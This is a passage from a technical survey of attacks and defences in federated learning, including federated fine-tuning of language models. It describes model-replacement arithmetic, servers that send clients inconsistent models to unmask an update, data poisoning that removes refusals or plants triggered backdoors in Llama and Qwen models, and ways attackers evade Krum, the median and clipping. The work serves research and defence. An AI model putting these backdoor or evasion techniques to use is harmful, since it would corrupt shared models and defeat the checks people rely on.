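Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) reached the same conclusion from the attacker's side in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. They found that secure aggregation makes their backdoor attack easier because it prevents the server from detecting abnormal updates and tracing them to particular participants. But they also argued that inspecting the updates would not have stopped the attack, since an attacker can train its update to look normal. If they are right, hiding the updates removes little protection against a skilled attacker during the round, but the server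 would still lose the ability to identify and exclude that attacker once the damage was discovered.

### Testing the combined model

The server can still measure the combined model's accuracy on its own test data and discard a round that makes the model worse, but this test will usually miss a backdoor.

The clients can help with these tests because together they have far more varied data than the server. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), the server sends the new model to ten randomly chosen clients, along with recent models that earlier clients accepted. Each client measures the models' error rates for each class of image in its own data. If the errors change much more between the last two models than they did in earlier rounds, the client votes to reject the new one, and the server discards the round if enough clients vote this way. The clients never see one another's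 updates, so the method works with secure aggregation.

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on two image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attacker tried to make the model label cars in front of a striped background as birds. None of the voting clients had such pictures. With a history of 20 rounds and five votes needed for rejection, the clients caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of the clean rounds. The server working alone also caught every attack, but wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of the clean rounds. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the clients made no errors. These rates come from small samples of five runs with three poisoned rounds each.

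They also tested an attacker who knew the defence and adjusted its update until the model passed the same check on the attacker's own data. The voting clients missed 11% of these attacks in one of three settings and none in the others, whereas the server alone missed a third of them in two settings. The attacker does not have the voting clients' data, so it cannot be sure its backdoor will have no visible side effects on that data.

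The voters detect a backdoor only through its side effects. In these tests, the attacker replaced the model in a single round, which caused a sudden change. An attacker who planted a backdoor gradually over many rounds might stay below the threshold each time, and each accepted model would then join the history that clients use to judge the next one. With a history of 10 rounds instead of 20, BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST.

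The vote can also fail if too many voters are malicious. Andreina and colleagues estimate that the method tolerates at most three malicious voters in ten, because some honest voters also misjudge the model when their data differ from the rest. If 20% of a large population is malicious, a random group of ten will include at least four malicious voters about one time in eight. An attacker who can create many accounts could exceed the limit far more often. Even when the vote works, the server discards the honest updates together with the bad one and still does not know whom to ban. An attacker who takes part in every round could therefore stop training altogether.

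It is unclear how well BaFFLe would work for language models. It compares error rates for a small number of image classes, and a model that writes free text has no obvious equivalent. The history of 20 models that clients download would also be much larger, at 280 gigabytes for a seven-billion-parameter language model compared with 200 megabytes for a 10-megabyte image model. With LoRA, clients could download about 720 megabytes of small matrices instead. But Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA for only 20 rounds, so training would have ended by the time the voters had enough history to compare.

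### What the sum reveals

The sum can contain private information, such as the sentences that Shrikanth and colleagues recovered. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a dishonest server that uses gradient inversion to plant its own backdoor. The attack worked on LLaMA-3.1-8B even when the server saw only the combined gradients, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Secure aggregation also does not prevent the server from changing the model after it receives a correct sum.

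The protection also depends on how many honest clients contribute. In the example, if the attacker told the server that its input was 60, the server would learn that the other two inputs add up to 11. If client 2 also colluded, the server would learn client 1's input.

A dishonest server can create this situation by inventing clients. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that, without a trusted directory of the clients' keys, the server could pose to client 1 as all the other clients and receive every share of client 1's secrets. A directory prevents the server from impersonating registered clients, but Gilbert (2022) notes in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* that it does not make those clients trustworthy. In an open network, where the server can enrol its own clients, the two-thirds threshold gives no assurance because nobody else knows how many of the registered clients belong to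 the server.

### Sending clients different models

A dishonest server can isolate one client's update, even when all the other clients are real and honest, by sending different models to different clients. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes this attack. The server sends the target the normal model and sends everyone else a model with parameters chosen so that training produces a gradient of zero. In a network built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, the server can do this by making the inputs to one layer always negative. If client 1 in the example were the target, the clients' inputs would be 4, 0 and 0. The masks would work as intended, but the total would be client 1's private value. The attack takes one round and works with any number of clients.

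Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated their attacks on image classifiers. Many language models do not use ReLU units, but LoRA offers an even simpler way to produce a zero gradient. If $G$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix $W_0+BA$, the gradients for the two small matrices are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial B}=GA^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A}=B^{\top}G$$

Both are zero if the server sets $A$ and $B$ to zero. A client that checks for this would notice, because LoRA training normally starts with only one of the matrices at zero.

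The clients with the manipulated model can also notice that their gradient is zero, although the target sees nothing unusual. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that these clients then withdraw, which would leave too few participants to unmask the target's update. Their second attack is harder to detect. The server alters the target's model so that two chosen parameters receive a gradient only if a particular image is in the training batch, and gives the other clients a model in which those parameters never receive one. Training otherwise looks normal. In tests with batches of up to 128 images, the attack revealed with about 99% accuracy whether the target had the image. All errors were false alarms, mostly caused by similar images.

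Clients can prevent both attacks by making sure they all received the same model. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends such a check. The clients could exchange hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the model, but they would have to sign the hashes because the server relays the clients' messages and could replace them. *Flamingo* (2023) describes a simpler solution that adds no overhead. Each client combines the hash with the seeds it uses to generate its shared masks. If two clients have different models, their masks no longer cancel, and the server receives a meaningless total.

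Neither check helps if the server sends the same malicious model to everyone. Clients could compare the base model with a public copy, as they could against MineGrad, but there is no public copy of the parameters that change in every round. Clients would have to check those parameters by verifying that the server combined the previous updates correctly.

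## What malicious clients can do to a shared language model

A malicious client may want to make the shared model useless, plant a backdoor in it, or remove its safety behaviour, such as its refusal to help with crimes. The server can measure the model's accuracy and test its safety behaviour by sending it harmful requests, but it cannot easily test for a backdoor whose trigger it does not know.

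The client can pursue any of these aims by running the normal training software on poisoned data or by crafting an update directly. Crafted updates are more powerful because no data could produce some of them. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is 0 or 1 for any data, but a client that crafts its own update can send 1,000.

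Poisoned data is easier to use because the attacker does not have to break into any software. The attacker may not even need its own client, since honest clients sometimes train on text that a stranger has doctored.

### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced the best-known crafted update, model replacement, in 2018. Averaging divides each client's update by the number of clients, so the attacker multiplies its update by that number in advance. Suppose 100 clients with equal weights take part in a round and the attacker wants the next model to be $x$. The server computes

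$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{1}{100}\Big(\Delta_{\text{adv}}+\sum_{k\,\text{honest}}\Delta_k\Big)$$

Setting $w_{t+1}=x$ and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_{\text{adv}}=100\,(x-w_t)-\sum_{k\,\text{honest}}\Delta_k\;\approx\;100\,(x-w_t)$$

The approximation works best late in training, when the honest updates are small and mostly cancel out.

For example, suppose the model is a single number, currently 10, and the 99 honest updates add up to zero. The attacker has trained a backdoored version with value 12. If it sent the true difference of 2, averaging would move the model only to 10.02. It sends 200 instead, which moves the model to 12.

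Limiting the size of updates weakens this attack, which depends on one very large update. If the server shrinks every update larger than 3 down to 3, the attacker can move the model by only 0.03 in a round. To reach 12, the attacker would need 67 clients in the same round, or 67 rounds in which the honest clients did not pull the model back. The limit does not prevent an attack by many clients who each stay within it.

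Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on a word-prediction model with 10 million parameters. They treated about 83,000 Reddit users as clients and selected 100 at random in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". One malicious client in one round made the model do so almost every time, without reducing its accuracy on other text. The backdoor faded as honest clients continued training, but even a fairly weak one worked for more than 20 rounds. A single round of poisoned data, without the multiplication, did not plant a backdoor.

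An attacker who could take part repeatedly and controlled 0.01% of the clients, or eight people, had an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed far more clients for a similar result, though the paper is inconsistent about how many. Its introduction gives 400, while its results section gives 2.5%, which would be about 2,000.

Backdoors with unusual trigger sentences lasted longer than those with common ones. Word embeddings made up 94% of this model's parameters, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own text, so honest clients seldom overwrite a backdoor if few of them use its trigger words. An unusual trigger also required a smaller change to the model. Replacing "is" in the pasta sentence with "tastes", a word about 800 times rarer in the Reddit data, halved the size of the update. A limit on update size is therefore least effective against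 backdoors triggered by rare inputs, and a server's tests are also least likely to include those inputs.

### Training a chat model on harmful answers

The attacks on modern language models mostly use poisoned data and target instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with suitable answers. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024), malicious clients otherwise followed the protocol but trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They took these examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset made for safety research, or had another language model write them.

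Ye and colleagues trained Llama2-7B with LoRA across ten clients, three of them malicious. Each client had 500 examples, and the server picked three clients at random in each of 100 rounds. The honest clients' examples were real conversations between people and chatbots, drawn from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The researchers then sent the finished model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and used a classifier called MD-Judge to decide whether each answer was safe.

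In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on the newer Llama3.1-8B and varied the share of malicious clients. The table shows the percentage of answers that MD-Judge classified as safe when the malicious clients used BeaverTails.

| Model | Malicious clients | Honest clients use LMSYS-Chat | Honest clients use WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | none | 66.2 | 43.3 |
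| Llama2-7B | 30% | 26.0 | 12.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | none | 75.8 | 53.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 20% | 20.8 | 10.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 30% | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40% | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 50% | 7.7 | 5.0 |

The machine-written examples did even more damage to Llama2-7B, reducing the share of safe answers from 66.2% to 11.4% with LMSYS-Chat. The model did not become noticeably less helpful. It scored 4.19 out of 10 on a general test of answer quality without the attack and 4.14 to 4.19 with it, so a server that checked only for usefulness would not have detected the attack.

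Tao and colleagues found that the safety of Llama3.1-8B fell by 55 percentage points with 20% malicious clients, the smallest share they tried, and by only another 13 when the share rose to 50%. A smaller share might therefore also do serious harm, but these results do not show at what share the effect begins.

Part of the explanation may be that safety behaviour is easy to lose. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes experiments by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples made a safety-trained model comply with over 90% of harmful requests. Those experiments used ordinary centralised fine-tuning, with no honest clients to counteract the harmful examples. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the three malicious clients had 1,500 harmful examples in total, but the honest clients had 3,500 conversations.

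Ye and colleagues also started from the version of Llama2-7B without safety training, so any refusals the model learned came from the honest clients' conversations, and the malicious clients interfered with that learning. When the honest clients' data came from WildChat, the model gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful requests even without an attack.

Six standard filters for suspicious updates raised the share of safe responses by at most about five percentage points. Ye and colleagues argue that the filters do little because malicious and honest clients teach the model mostly the same behaviour, answering in detail without refusing. Tao and colleagues, however, hold that the two kinds of update can be distinguished, and their defence relies on a classifier trained to do so.

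Repairing the model after training worked much better. Ye and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 examples of safe refusals and ordinary helpful answers, and the server fine-tuned the finished model on them for 500 steps. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, this raised the share of safe responses from 26.0% to 84.2%, well above the 66.2% for the model trained without an attack. The repair is compatible with secure aggregation because the server does not need to see individual updates. However, the attack had no hidden trigger, so the experiment did not test whether the same repair would remove a backdoor.

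### Backdoors in fine-tuned language models

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted five existing backdoor attacks to federated LoRA fine-tuning. Ten clients took part in all 20 rounds, and up to four of them were malicious. The malicious clients trained on poisoned examples and enlarged their updates by a factor of 1.2, far less than model replacement requires. Depending on the test, the attacker tried to make the model answer with negative sentiment, refuse ordinary requests, or comply with harmful ones. The table gives the range of success rates across the five attacks when the server used plain averaging. The rates in brackets are for the same behaviour without the trigger.

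| Attacker's aim | Llama2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative answers | 44–92% (0–3%) | 18–52% (1–15%) | 7–38% (0%) |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 40–91% (0–1%) | 36–85% (0–1%) | 21–41% (0–4%) |
| Complying with harmful requests | 43–57% (40–47%) | 28–38% (28–32%) | 38–46% (45–64%) |

The attacks on sentiment and refusals produced real backdoors, since the model behaved almost normally when the trigger was absent. Their success varied widely between models and attacks. The attempt to make harmful compliance depend on a trigger failed, because the models complied about as often without it. The attack had damaged their safety behaviour in general. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, but it does not explain the result for Llama, which complied with at most 1% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger when Chen and colleagues filtered out suspected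 attackers.

A backdoor can also enter through honest clients who unknowingly collect poisoned examples that an attacker has published on the web or in crowdsourced datasets. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied this attack in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B to answer factual questions, using LoRA, ten clients and 100 rounds. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a short meaningless string. When 10% of every client's examples were poisoned, the backdoor worked on 93% to over 99% of questions that contained the trigger. "Firstly" worked about as well as the meaningless strings.

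The result depended strongly on how many clients had the poison:

| Clients with poisoned data | Poison in each one's data | Poison in all data | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | under 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | over 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | over 70% |

Zhao and colleagues explain this by dividing an affected client's update into a part that improves the model's answers and a part that pushes the model towards the backdoor. The second part points in nearly the same direction for every affected client, so averaging doesn't cancel it, but each clean client dilutes it. If only one client in ten is affected, averaging removes nine tenths of the push. Poisoned data also appears to be more effective when spread thinly, since 2% across all clients did at least as well as 4% concentrated in four of them.

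The poisoned examples had the strongest effect on client updates early in training. Once the model had learned the backdoor, those examples produced little error, and the affected clients' updates became similar to everyone else's. A server is therefore best able to detect this kind of attack in the early rounds.

LoRA may give malicious clients another way to attack the model with crafted updates. The server usually receives each client's matrices $A$ and $B$ separately, although only their product changes the model. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2 that exploits a server's failure to check this product.

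### How many malicious clients it takes

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that much of this research exaggerates the danger to systems already in use. The attacks and defences they reviewed typically assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. They consider it realistic for at most 0.1% of clients to poison their data and at most 0.01% to send crafted updates, which requires control of the phone's software. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, and buying them at $25 each would cost an attacker $2.5 million, not counting the cost of writing the code. Someone with that many compromised phones could make money more directly, for example by stealing bank logins.

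One study tested attacks meant to ruin training on two image classifiers and a model of shopping records, with 1,000 to 34,000 simulated clients. When the server limited the size of updates, the attacks usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, even with 1% of clients malicious. This limit takes little computation and worked as well as more elaborate filters. Plain averaging was less safe. The paper's introduction reports that crafted updates from 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%, although its results section gives a loss of only about two points.

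Random selection accounts for much of this resistance. If the server picks 50 clients per round and 0.01% of the population is malicious, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. Larger rounds are less protected. With 5,000 clients, the top of the typical range given in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, about 39% of rounds would include an attacker. If the size of updates isn't limited, a single malicious update can ruin a plain average over any number of clients.

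Their argument convinced some researchers who design attacks. *BadSampler* (2024) criticises earlier work for unrealistic assumptions and tests its attack within the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed. But those ranges come from systems in which an operator controls who takes part, with safeguards that an open network lacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts, and they dismiss crafted updates from banks and hospitals because such partners have contracts and professionally maintained software.

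Researchers have openly disagreed about backdoors in federated learning. The reference list of *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, includes both "Can you really backdoor federated learning?" and "Attack of the tails: Yes, you really can backdoor federated learning".

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' results give some support to both sides. Their eight malicious clients made up 0.01% of the population, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept as realistic for crafted updates, and planted a backdoor that worked half the time. But the server did not limit the size of updates. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a limit and random noise, the attack needed at least 5% of the clients in a round, or 50 out of 1,000. Even then, five of the ten trigger sentences required updates larger than the limit allowed. So a size limit helps against backdoors too, though less reliably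 than against attempts to ruin training. Limits and noise strong enough to stop the attack completely also made the model much worse at predicting words.

The experiments on large language models do not settle the dispute for phones, because they used much higher shares of malicious or affected clients, from 10% to all of them. Those shares are plausible in a small group, where one hospital out of ten is already 10%, or in an open network with fake identities. Ye and colleagues repeated their attack with 50 and 100 clients, keeping 30% of them malicious, and the safe share fell from about 55% to about 10% in both cases. This shows that the attack still works in a larger group with the same proportion of attackers, but not that a few attackers can overcome a large number of honest clients.

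### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Research on centralised training gives reason to doubt that the attacker's share is the right measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for larger models, up to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

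The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for this model would have been 260 million tokens. The smallest model was no easier to poison, although it trained on less than a twentieth as much clean text.

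Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Unlike the models in Chen and colleagues' federated test, the model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, possibly because Souly and colleagues included a matching refusal for every poisoned example, which taught the model to distinguish the two cases.

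These results have limits even for centralised training. The backdoors were simple. In a related test, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened during further training on clean text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later fine-tuning that turns a model into a safe assistant.

The figure of 250 does not carry over directly to federated averaging. In centralised training, each step starts from the previous step's model, so the effects of poisoned documents accumulate. In federated averaging, a malicious client may train the backdoor perfectly into its own copy of the model, but the server then averages that copy with others that were not trained on the trigger. Zhao and colleagues' single affected client failed for this reason, although it trained on its poisoned examples repeatedly over the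 100 rounds.

The result should carry over better when clients take only one gradient step per round. The weighted average of their updates then equals a step on all their data together, so a poisoned example counts as much as it would in a centralised batch of that size. But 250 poisoned examples may still not be enough. Souly and colleagues found that poisoning was less efficient when each batch contained more poisoned examples, and they suggest that an attack requires a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. Federated training takes fewer, larger steps, so an attacker may need more poisoned examples to reach that number.

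A direct test would keep the number of poisoned clients fixed while adding honest ones. None of these federated experiments did this. Ye and colleagues increased the malicious and honest clients together, and Zhao and colleagues always used ten clients. The result would matter for training on phones. If 0.1% of a billion phones each held one poisoned message, the total of a million would be 4,000 times the number that sufficed in centralised training, but averaging might still dilute them until they had no effect.

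The finding applies most directly to open networks that train on public text. An attacker can put poisoned documents on the web without joining the network, and honest clients will train on them. Repeating a client's calculation would not expose the attack, because the client has trained correctly on the text it received.

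## Filters that read each client's update

A server that can read every update can shrink or discard suspicious ones before combining them. Without this filtering, a single malicious client that knows what the others send can force any fixed weighted average to any value, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). The proof uses the same arithmetic as model replacement.

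### The main rules and what they must see

Suppose five clients each send one number: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20. The mean is −3.2, so the attacker who sent −20 has reversed the direction of the model's update. The best-known defences handle this in different ways.

Clipping limits the length of each update. If an update $\Delta$ is longer than a bound $C$, the server multiplies it by $C/\lVert\Delta\rVert$, which shortens it to length $C$ without changing its direction. With a bound of 2, the attacker's update of −20 becomes −2.

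For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median sorts the clients' values and picks the middle one, while the trimmed mean drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values and averages the rest. The trimmed mean is safe only if $k$ is at least the number of malicious clients. Both rules require an honest majority.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks the one update that has the closest neighbours. If at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, the score of client $i$ is

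$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The lowest score wins. With $n=5$ and $f=1$, the server compares each update with its two nearest neighbours. The two clients that sent 1.0 score 0.01, those that sent 1.1 and 0.9 score 0.02, and the attacker scores about 878. Krum ignores distant updates because two attackers could otherwise collude: one would send an extreme value to shift the centre of all the updates, and the other would send that centre and win. The guarantee requires $n>2f+2$. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest scores.

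Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, compare the clients with a reference. The server collects a small, clean dataset of its own, often fewer than 100 examples, and trains on it in every round to get a trusted update $\Delta_0$. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, or zero if the cosine is negative:

$$T_i=\max\!\left(0,\frac{\langle\Delta_i,\Delta_0\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i$$

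The server rescales every update to the length of its own reference update, then averages them, weighted by trust score. Suppose the reference is (1, 0) and three clients send (2, 0), (3, 4) and (−20, 0). Their trust scores are 1, 0.6 and 0. After rescaling, the first two updates are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their weighted average is (0.85, 0.3).

| Rule | Result for the five numbers | What the server must see |
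|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −3.2 | Only the sum |
| Clipping at 2 | 0.4 | The length of each update, then the sum of the clipped updates |
| Median | 1.0 | Every client's value for every parameter |
| Trimmed mean, $k=1$ | 0.97 | Every client's value for every parameter |
| Krum, $f=1$ | 1.0 | The distance between every two updates, then the winning update |
| FLTrust, reference 1.0 | 1.0 | The length of each update and its angle to the reference, then the weighted sum |

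In practice, the server usually gets this information by reading the updates in full. Cryptographic methods can compute some of it on hidden updates.

### Why some error remains when honest clients differ

Now suppose there is no attacker. Four clients send 1, and a clinic whose patients have a rare disease sends 5. The mean is 1.8, but the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give 1. All three discard the update from the only client with data on that disease, and they will do the same in every round.

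Heterogeneity, $G$, measures how far honest clients' updates differ from one another. If $H$ is the set of honest clients and $\bar\Delta$ is their average update,

$$G^2=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H}\lVert\Delta_k-\bar\Delta\rVert^2$$

In the example, $G^2=(4\times0.8^2+3.2^2)/5=2.56$, so $G=1.6$.

A cleverer rule could not solve the problem, even if it could assume that at most one of the five clients is malicious. If the client that sent 5 is the attacker, the honest updates are all 1 and the right answer is 1. If one of the clients that sent 1 is the attacker, the honest updates are 1, 1, 1 and 5, and the right answer is 2. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so its answer must be wrong in at least one of them. If it answers 1, its squared error in the second case is 1, which is a third of $G^2=3$.

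Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give the general form of this limit. For any rule that keeps the squared error within a fixed multiple of $G^2$, that multiple is at least

$$\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

With ten clients, three of them malicious, the limit is 0.75. The known guarantees for actual rules are much weaker. For Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proved a multiple of 10.5 in this case, and Bareilles and colleagues reduced it to 10.2. They also gave the first robustness proof for Multi-Krum, which practitioners had long preferred to Krum, and their multiple for it is 7.8. All these errors disappear if honest clients send identical updates. Blanchard and colleagues' original guarantee made a similar assumption, that every honest client draws its data from the same distribution.

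*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that, in the worst case, the error stays proportional to $G^2$ times the share of malicious clients, however long training continues. The paper also shows that a model can avoid this limit if it is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, because the honest gradients then all shrink towards zero during training, and so do the differences between them. This may help with large language models, but no model can fit two clients whose data give different answers to the same question.

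Their experiments with handwritten digits show how much a filter can reduce accuracy even without attackers. They trained a model with 20 honest clients on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum and 80.4% for the median. The lower figures correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits.

An attacker can exploit this weakness without sending anything abnormal. In what Karimireddy and colleagues call a mimic attack, all the malicious clients copy one honest client's update, which makes that client's data seem more typical than they are. No filter can tell the copies from a genuine update. When five of 25 clients were malicious and each honest client held different digits, accuracy was 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with the median, but 92.7% with plain averaging.

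Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server groups the updates at random, for example in pairs, averages each group and applies the filter to the averages. The averages differ less than the individual updates do, so the filter is less likely to ignore a minority of clients. With the median as the filter, pairing raised accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% without attackers, and from 64.3% to 78.6% under the mimic attack. But one malicious client can corrupt a whole group's average, so pairing may double the share of malicious inputs to the filter. Centred clipping, which limits how far each update may lie from an initial guess of the average, gave better results in their experiments. It reached 91.5% under the mimic attack even without bucketing, but someone has to choose a suitable limit.

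Another concern about using the median for language models is that its worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of parameters, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For a LoRA update of 17.9 million parameters, that is a factor of about 4,200. Karimireddy and colleagues suspect that this growth comes from how theorists measure the error, and in their experiments the median often did better than Krum.

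### Attackers who know the rule

The differences between honest clients can also hide an informed attacker's influence. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example for the median. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which came from an honest client but moves the model in the opposite direction to the honest average.

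Krum has a similar weakness. Attackers can all send the same small update pointing slightly against the honest average, so that they are one another's closest neighbours. Suppose five honest clients send −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two attackers each send −0.1. With $f=2$, Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its three nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest score. The attackers score 0.82 and the best honest client scores 1.02, so Krum selects −0.1 although the honest average is 1. The attack requires a good estimate of the honest average.

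Cao and colleagues tested their method, FLTrust, against attackers who knew how it worked. An attack designed for Krum had raised Krum's error rate on handwritten digits from 10% to 90%. They adapted the same approach to FLTrust and gave the attackers full knowledge of the other clients' updates and the server's reference. Even with 60% of clients malicious, FLTrust's error rate was 4%, the same as plain averaging without an attack. FLTrust can withstand a malicious majority because it compares clients with trusted data instead of with one another.

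These tests used images and motion-sensor data from phones. The method also works only if the server's data resemble the clients' data, which is harder to arrange for a language model than for a model that recognizes ten digits. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset. But if an honest client's user writes in another language or about something the employees never mention, the client could send an update nearly at right angles to the reference and receive almost no weight.

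### Older filters on language models

In an early test reported in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), clipping considerably limited known backdoor attacks on a model that recognizes handwritten characters. The paper warns, however, that an attacker could design the worst possible update within the clipping bound.

Clipping was less effective on text. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60% to 70% of the time after clipping. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, the success rate after clipping was about 43%.

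*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that changes only the embeddings of rare words. Clipping updates to the strictest bound that preserved the model's normal performance slowed the attack slightly, but the backdoor ended up almost as effective as without clipping. This fits Bagdasaryan and colleagues' finding that rare triggers need smaller updates. Tighter bounds weakened the backdoor but also made the model worse. The attack does not work on ordinary LoRA training, which freezes the embeddings.

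Filters that compare clients have also done badly against clients that train on harmful answers. The six that Ye and colleagues tried barely helped, and Tao and colleagues got similar results with seven on Llama3.1-8B when 30% of clients were malicious. The older filters do sometimes help, since on Qwen2.5-7B Multi-Krum raised the share of safe answers from 44% to 59% in one test and from 38% to 61% in another.

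Both studies used a setting that is especially hard for these filters, since only three of the ten clients took part in each round. Krum's guarantee did not apply because it requires at least five clients in a round to tolerate one attacker. With three malicious clients among the ten, about 18% of rounds would have a malicious majority, and the median fails in those rounds too. The filters might work better with more clients per round.

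### Safe-FedLLM

Tao and colleagues' own defence, Safe-FedLLM, uses a classifier, or probe, trained in advance to recognise malicious LoRA updates. It does not rely on comparing clients within a round.

Before federated training begins, the server simulates it with honest and malicious clients and labels their updates. For each local training step $t$, it takes the change in the LoRA matrices $B$ in the model's first layer, $B_t-B_0$, and arranges the numbers into a single vector. It then scales this vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters. The probe is a logistic regression, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector $\tilde{x}$ and converts it to a probability that the update is malicious:

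$$s=\sigma(a^{\top}\tilde{x}+c),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $a$ and $c$ are the weights and the constant that the probe has learned. A step counts as malicious if $s$ is at least 0.8. During federated training, the server uses the probe to give each client a weight between 0 and 1, and multiplies this by the client's usual weight in the average. If the clients' average weight in a round is below 0.2, the server keeps the old model. Tao and colleagues tested three ways of setting the weights:

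- The step-level version examines every local step. A client's weight is the share of its steps that look harmless, with recent rounds counting more.
- The client-level version examines only the final update in each round and averages the results over the rounds in which the client took part.
- The shadow-level version has each client train a second set of LoRA matrices that is not part of the shared model and exists only for the probe to examine. If a share $\rho$ of the steps looks malicious, the weight is $(1-\rho)^7$. Three suspicious steps out of ten reduce it to 0.08.

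The probe becomes less accurate as the shared model changes, so the step-level and client-level versions stop updating the weights after round 20 of 100. The third version can keep monitoring the clients because its shadow matrices are separate from the shared model.

The tests followed Ye and colleagues' design. For each model and each source of honest data, the table shows the percentage of answers that MD-Judge classified as safe when 30% of clients were malicious and trained on BeaverTails.

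| Method | Llama3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat | Llama3.1-8B, WildChat | Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 75.8 | 53.8 | 96.2 | 95.0 |
| Plain average | 14.8 | 7.9 | 44.2 | 37.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.3 | 6.0 | 43.5 | 43.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.6 | 4.4 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Safe-FedLLM, step level | 76.3 | 52.5 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Safe-FedLLM, client level | 66.0 | 54.8 | 56.7 | 75.8 |
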